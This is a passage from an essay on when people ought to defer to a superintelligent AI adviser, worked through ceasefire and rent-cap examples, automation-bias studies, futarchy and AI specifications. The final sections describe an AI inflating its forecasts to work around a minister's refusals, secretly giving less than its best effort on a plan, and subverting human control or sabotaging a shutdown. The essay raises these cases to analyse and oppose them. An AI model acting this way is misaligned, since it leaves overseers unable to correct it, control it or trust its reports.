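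In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most.

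Horowitz and Kahn see this as a move from distrust to overconfidence and then to better judgement. The switching rate alone can't establish that, because it doesn't separate good switches from bad ones. It also makes people look more independent than they were. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so roughly half of it should have contradicted the participant's first answer. If people rarely switched when the advice agreed with them, a rate of 25% means they switched in about half of all disagreements, even though the advice was right only about half the time. Participants couldn't have known the advice was that unreliable, since the researchers described some of the advisers as extensively tested.

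Identifying aircraft is a job for junior personnel, so the experiment's results apply more to a duty officer than to a cabinet. Real accidents suggest that trained officers can rely on machines too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe two from 2003, in which errors by the American Patriot missile system contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine Army and Navy air defence, cars and airliners, and warn that this bias can cause knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. Horowitz (2026) expects the bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 security practitioners about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, but what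 practitioners say in a survey may differ from what they do when AI contradicts them.

These results may be consistent, because people seem to resist advice about policies on which they already have opinions and accept it on unfamiliar tasks where they have none. If so, voters may give too little weight to a superintelligent adviser's advice on the rent cap, while the officers who use the adviser every night may give its advice too much. Explaining the advice may not help either group much. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explaining an AI's advice reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

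### When a belief is strong enough to act on

Even someone who has given the system exactly the right weight still has to turn a probability into a decision. Suppose that acting gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, both compared with waiting. With a probability p of success, acting is better on average if

pG − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, you should act when success is more likely than not. If the loss is ten times the gain, you should act only when the probability of success is above 10/11, or about 91%. So someone can fully accept the system's estimate of that probability and still be right to reject its recommendation, if the system put a lower value on the possible loss than they do.

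The table applies this to the general's original 20%, his revised 37% and the system's 70%, counting a lasting ceasefire as success.

| Loss from a failed ceasefire, compared with the gain from a lasting one | Threshold | At 20% | At 37% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 17% | Sign | Sign | Sign |
| Half | 33% | Refuse | Sign | Sign |
| Equal | 50% | Refuse | Refuse | Sign |
| Three times | 75% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
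| Ten times | 91% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Whether the forecast is 37% or 70% affects the decision only if the loss from a failed ceasefire is between about 0.6 and 2.3 times the gain from a lasting one. The cabinet should find out whether its members' views of the stakes fall in that range before it spends weeks arguing over the forecast. A minister who thinks the loss would be ten times the gain will refuse the ceasefire under either forecast.

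The obvious reply is that this way of thinking makes waiting look free. The 60,000 extra deaths that the system expects from two more years of fighting come to 2,500 a month if they are evenly spread. G and L have to include those deaths. If a minister has left out a cost of waiting W, the real gain from acting is G + W and the real loss is L − W, so the threshold falls to

(L − W) / (G + L)

Suppose a minister would gain 1 if an action succeeded, lose 10 if it failed, and lose 5 by waiting. The minister should act if the probability of success is above 45%. Leaving out the loss from waiting would raise that threshold to 91%. If waiting would lose at least as much as failure, the minister should act at any probability of success above zero.

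Waiting is better than acting now only if the government might learn something that would change its decision. People often defend waiting because it keeps their options open, and ceding a province is hard to undo, but the deaths of soldiers during the delay are irreversible too. Suppose, leaving aside the province itself, that a lasting ceasefire is equivalent to saving 60,000 lives compared with fighting on, and a failed one is equivalent to losing 60,000. If the ceasefire has a 70% chance of lasting, signing now gains 0.7 × 60,000 − 0.3 × 60,000 = 24,000 lives on average. If three months of waiting would reveal for certain whether the ceasefire would last, the government could sign only in the good case and, after subtracting the 7,500 deaths during the delay, gain 0.7 × (60,000 − 7,500) = 36,750. Waiting for that information would be better than signing now for delays of up to about ten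 months. No real inquiry would be that informative, so the sensible delay is shorter, and a government that waits without looking for anything in particular gains nothing.

### Finding the disputed claim

A disagreement may concern the forecast, the causal estimate, the weighing of values or the recommendation. One way to find out which is to ask people whether they would change their minds if one particular worry were removed. In the carbon tax survey, most said they would not. A minister can likewise ask the general whether he would sign if the ceasefire had a 95% chance of lasting. If he still would not, the 70% figure isn't his real objection, and he should explain what is.

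People asked why they disagree can give a respectable answer instead of a true one, and they may not know their own reasons. Value judgments can also be hard to separate from factual estimates, because someone has to decide whose deaths to count before the system can estimate their number. Still, asking takes little effort and can expose assumptions that the system never stated. For example, tenants who don't believe the council will rehouse anyone are disputing a causal claim, even if they seem to be only defending their homes.

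If the two sides disagree about a forecast, both can make predictions that will resolve soon. Suppose the system and the general find ten unrelated events that could happen over the next two months, and the system gives each a 70% chance while the general gives each 40%. If seven of them happen, that result is about 6 times as likely on the system's figures as on the general's ((0.7/0.4)⁷ × (0.3/0.6)³ ≈ 6). Someone who began with no preference between them should now be about 86% confident in the system's figures. If only five happen, the evidence favours the general by about two to one.

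However, they may agree about the next two months and disagree only about the third year. A neighbour that plans to attack later has reason to behave well until then. The predictions should therefore concern things that would already look different if the general were right, such as orders for bridging equipment or the length of conscription. The government can also ask the system about facts that its own spies already know and the system doesn't, and score the answers the same day.

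Trying a policy on a small scale works better for causal claims. In the economic case, the council can end the cap in a quarter of the buildings, chosen at random. The war case has no good equivalent. The two armies could try a 60-day truce on one stretch of the front, but the neighbour could use it to move troops to another stretch. Suppose the general thinks such a truce would hold 95% of the time if a full ceasefire is going to last, and 80% of the time if it isn't. If the truce held, his estimate of the chance that a full ceasefire will last would rise only from 37% to 41%. If the neighbour broke it, his estimate would fall to 13%. So only a broken truce would change his estimate much, and it would confirm the doubts he already had.

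### Keeping a record of refusals

The government can record each time it overrides the system. A useful entry would contain the advice, both sides' probabilities, the reason for the refusal and a date for checking the result. Over time, the recorded reasons would show which kinds of objection tend to be right. Later ministers could see, for example, whether officials who cite secret information are right more often than those who say that a war is unprecedented. Lange's four grounds for withholding deference would be natural headings for the record.

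When disagreements are large, it takes relatively few forecasts to tell who is more accurate. Suppose officials give a 30% chance to events to which the system gives 70%, and the system is correct. The officials' average Brier score will be 0.37 and the system's 0.21 (lower is better). The expected gap would reach twice its standard error after about 21 such forecasts. A whole government might override the system that often within months on smaller matters, though a cabinet won't make 21 decisions about ceding provinces.

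The record has a serious gap because people often can't find out whether advice they refused was right. If the cabinet rejects the ceasefire, nobody will ever know whether it would have lasted five years. The cabinet can still score the system's forecasts for the course it chose, such as the forecast that the front line would hardly move for a year. On minor questions, it could sometimes choose at random between the official's choice and the system's, and compare the results later.

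Keeping a record could also make officials afraid to refuse the system's advice. An official who will be blamed for a bad refusal but never for a bad acceptance will soon stop refusing, and the government will lose whatever independent judgement it had. The record should therefore also score the cases where people followed the advice, and officials should be judged by how good their probabilities were over many decisions.

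### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) proposed a constitution that separates questions of value from questions of fact. He calls the system futarchy. Voters elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare, which might include income, health, leisure and inequality. People then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would increase national welfare as measured.

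Traders place one set of bets on welfare if the policy passes and another on welfare if it doesn't. The organisers refund all bets in the set whose condition isn't met. The difference between the two prices is supposed to show the policy's effect on welfare.

Hanson explains in *Futarchy* that the proposal depends on three assumptions: that democracies often adopt bad policies because they ignore what informed people know, that it isn't very hard to tell afterwards whether a nation is doing well, and that betting markets are very good at combining information. He wouldn't just put the experts in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. These risks are also a reason to prefer a market to a single official superintelligence. A general who thought the system was wrong could bet against it and make money if he was right. An insincere system would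 have to risk money on its false forecasts, which might deter it unless it stood to gain more from the policy than it lost on the bets.

The best-known objection is that these prices may not show what a policy would cause. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares them to studies of vitamin D. People with more vitamin D in their blood have lower death rates, but they are also thinner and richer, and trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

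In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson describes a real market based on one of Dynomight's thought experiments. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds the bets on the other coin. At the start, A was more likely to land heads, but traders priced B far above it. This was sensible, because if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. A bet on B therefore counted only if B was certain to land heads.

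The same thing could happen with a ceasefire. If traders expect the government to sign only after its spies report good news, they will bet that any ceasefire it signs will last. The resulting high price would be weak evidence of what would happen if the government signed today.

Hanson accepts that the prices are misleading when new information arrives between the bet and the decision, but he thinks governments can avoid this. They could decide immediately after the market closes, let people with inside knowledge trade, and treat "wait" as one of the options. Prices are also reliable when the government chooses at random. These are good answers for many economic policies. In a war, however, inside trading would help the enemy, because the enemy can see the prices too, and no cabinet would choose at random when a province is at stake.

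Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Where are all the decision markets*, is that a market produces a price without a model behind it. The government can't see which assumptions the traders made or correct them later. That matters a lot to a minister who has to explain to 900,000 people why she is giving up their province.

The measure of welfare must also include an exact value for the province, which representatives must agree on before the betting starts. The citizen who thinks a state may never hand its people to an occupier would reject any figure. Futarchy would at least make the dispute explicit, since people would be voting directly on how much the province counts. But Hanson describes futarchy as untried, and a war would be a bad first test of it.

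### Letting AI have tested opinions

Scott Alexander makes a more modest proposal on Astral Codex Ten. Companies train their AI systems to avoid opinions on controversial subjects, so a system that could help people think about those subjects either declines or repeats what the user already believes. If companies removed the restriction, their systems might express the opinions of the company, the government or an angry public. Alexander suggests using forecasting as a neutral test. Researchers would certify the method of reasoning that predicts events most accurately, and AI systems could then apply it to contested questions.

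He still wouldn't have the AI tell anyone how to vote. It would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss with the voter which she preferred. If someone asked whether to marry her partner, it might give an 85% chance of divorce within five years and leave the choice to her. A superintelligent adviser could treat the ceasefire the same way, forecasting the results of each option without recommending one.

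This would remove the part of the advice that people have most reason to resent. It wouldn't make the advice neutral, since the AI would still choose which outcomes to describe. If it predicts a recession under one candidate and leaves out civil liberties under both, it pushes the voter toward the other candidate. The certificate also covers only the kinds of question in the test, mostly short-range ones with clear answers. Alexander doubts that it extends to questions like the effects of mass immigration over several decades. A company could also let its own biases into a certified system. When systems conflict, Alexander would use prediction markets to decide which to believe.

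He is pessimistic about whether people would listen. He sees intelligent people repeat claims online that any AI could immediately tell them were false. He hopes that many good forecasts over many years would restore the trust that experts lost through a few very bad ones. He himself rejected the AI forecasts about a treaty, which suggests that restoring trust could be slow.

### What the system should do when people refuse its advice

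All these procedures assume that the system won't work around a refusal. Asimov's Machines did, by adjusting their advice to allow for disobedience. In a milder case, if a minister always subtracts 20 points from a system's forecasts, the system could learn to report 90% when its estimate is 70%.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to treat users who reject ordinary advice as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. A stricter rule applies when people with proper authority tell Claude to stop or try to correct it. Claude may disagree, and Anthropic says it doesn't want blind obedience, but Claude must not undermine their control "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". For now, this rule takes priority over Claude's other ethical principles.

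Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values or false beliefs without anyone noticing, including the model. A mistaken system and a correct one could be equally confident, and people need a way to stop the mistaken one. This means they will sometimes stop a system that was right. Anthropic limits the rule to the current period of AI development and expects parts of its thinking to look misguided later, so the text leaves open what a proven superintelligence should do.

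Another of its rules, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear that it is holding back. This matters a great deal for override records. Suppose the cabinet rejects the ceasefire and asks the system to plan the defence instead. If the system secretly gave the plan less than its best effort, the war would go worse, and the record would wrongly show that the cabinet should have listened.

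OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last updated on 18 August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*). The update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The document also covers how models should handle conflicting instructions (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version, describes its core as a chain of command with five levels. Under such a chain, a minister's refusal would presumably count as an instruction, and the model would have no right to work around her because it believed she was wrong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document partly a target, so it isn't evidence that the models already behave this way.

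Some critics think Anthropic has a harder task than developers whose systems only follow instructions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* worries that a system with its own idea of the greater good could decide it has to subvert human control to achieve it. A system that only followed instructions would have less reason to do so. The commenter adds that if developers give a system complicated goals, its failure to cooperate no longer clearly shows that something has gone wrong, because it might be refusing on principle. People would then lose one of the best signals for agreeing to stop.

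This point is strong for refusals to help but weaker for resistance to being stopped. Anthropic's text rules out such resistance whatever the motive, so a Claude model's sabotage of a shutdown would still be a clear warning sign. The commenter could answer that by then the warning might come too late. A system that only follows instructions is also dangerous, because it would obey a government that wanted to start a war.

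### The ceasefire

In the war case, the cabinet should first ask the people who reject the ceasefire whether they would accept it at 95%. Those who would not are objecting to the loss of the province itself, and the cabinet owes them a political answer. Most of the retired generals would presumably say yes, so their dispute is about the neighbour's intentions, where evidence can help.

Each minister should then write down how bad a failed ceasefire would be compared with how good a lasting one would be. Suppose most of them settle on one and a half times as bad. They should then accept the terms only if the chance of a lasting ceasefire is above 60%. The system's estimate of 70% is above that threshold and the general's 37% is below it, so the rearmament plan his spy found could decide the matter. The general should show it to the system. If the system had already allowed for such a plan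 and stays at 70%, he has lost his best reason for refusing. If it drops to 45%, both estimates are below the threshold, and the cabinet should reject these terms.

It could then ask for better ones. An agreement that stops the fighting now and transfers land only in stages would do less harm if it failed, so a lower chance of success would be enough to justify signing. If a failed ceasefire would do only half as much harm as a lasting one would do good, a 45% chance of it lasting would be enough.

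A short delay could be justified if the government used it to test specific predictions about the neighbour's army, but with 2,500 people dying each month, the delay needs a deadline. If the cabinet decides to fight on, it should record the system's forecast for the front line and set a date to reconsider. If the line hardly moves in the following year, the generals who expected a breakthrough will clearly have been wrong about that, though they could still be right about the ceasefire.

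### The rent cap

The council has an easier decision because it can act in steps. It should ask tenants whether they would accept ending the cap if everyone who had to move got a similar home nearby. Those who say yes but don't believe the council would provide one are like the Americans who didn't expect a tax refund. A promise won't persuade them, but the council could build or buy the homes first.

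If the council then ends the cap in a quarter of the buildings, about 6,250 of the expected 25,000 households would have to move, assuming they are evenly spread. The possible loss is smaller than under the full plan, and the council can stop after a year, but the households that have already left won't get their old homes back. Keeping the cap also does harm if the system is right that the city is losing about 4,000 rented homes a year.

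Before the first stage, the system and the housing researchers who disagree with it should each predict how many of the affected households will leave and how many building permits the city will issue. A betting market could also forecast the departures, and Dynomight's objection would be weak there because a lottery chooses the buildings. The permits would be early evidence about the 50,000 extra homes, though builders may apply for few at first because they doubt the repeal will last.

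The council might accept all the forecasts and still vote to keep the cap because it cares more about present tenants. The record should then give that as the reason and not count the vote for or against the councillors' accuracy. The system should help them run the cap as well as possible, for example by finding which landlords are about to sell and what repairs would persuade them to stay.
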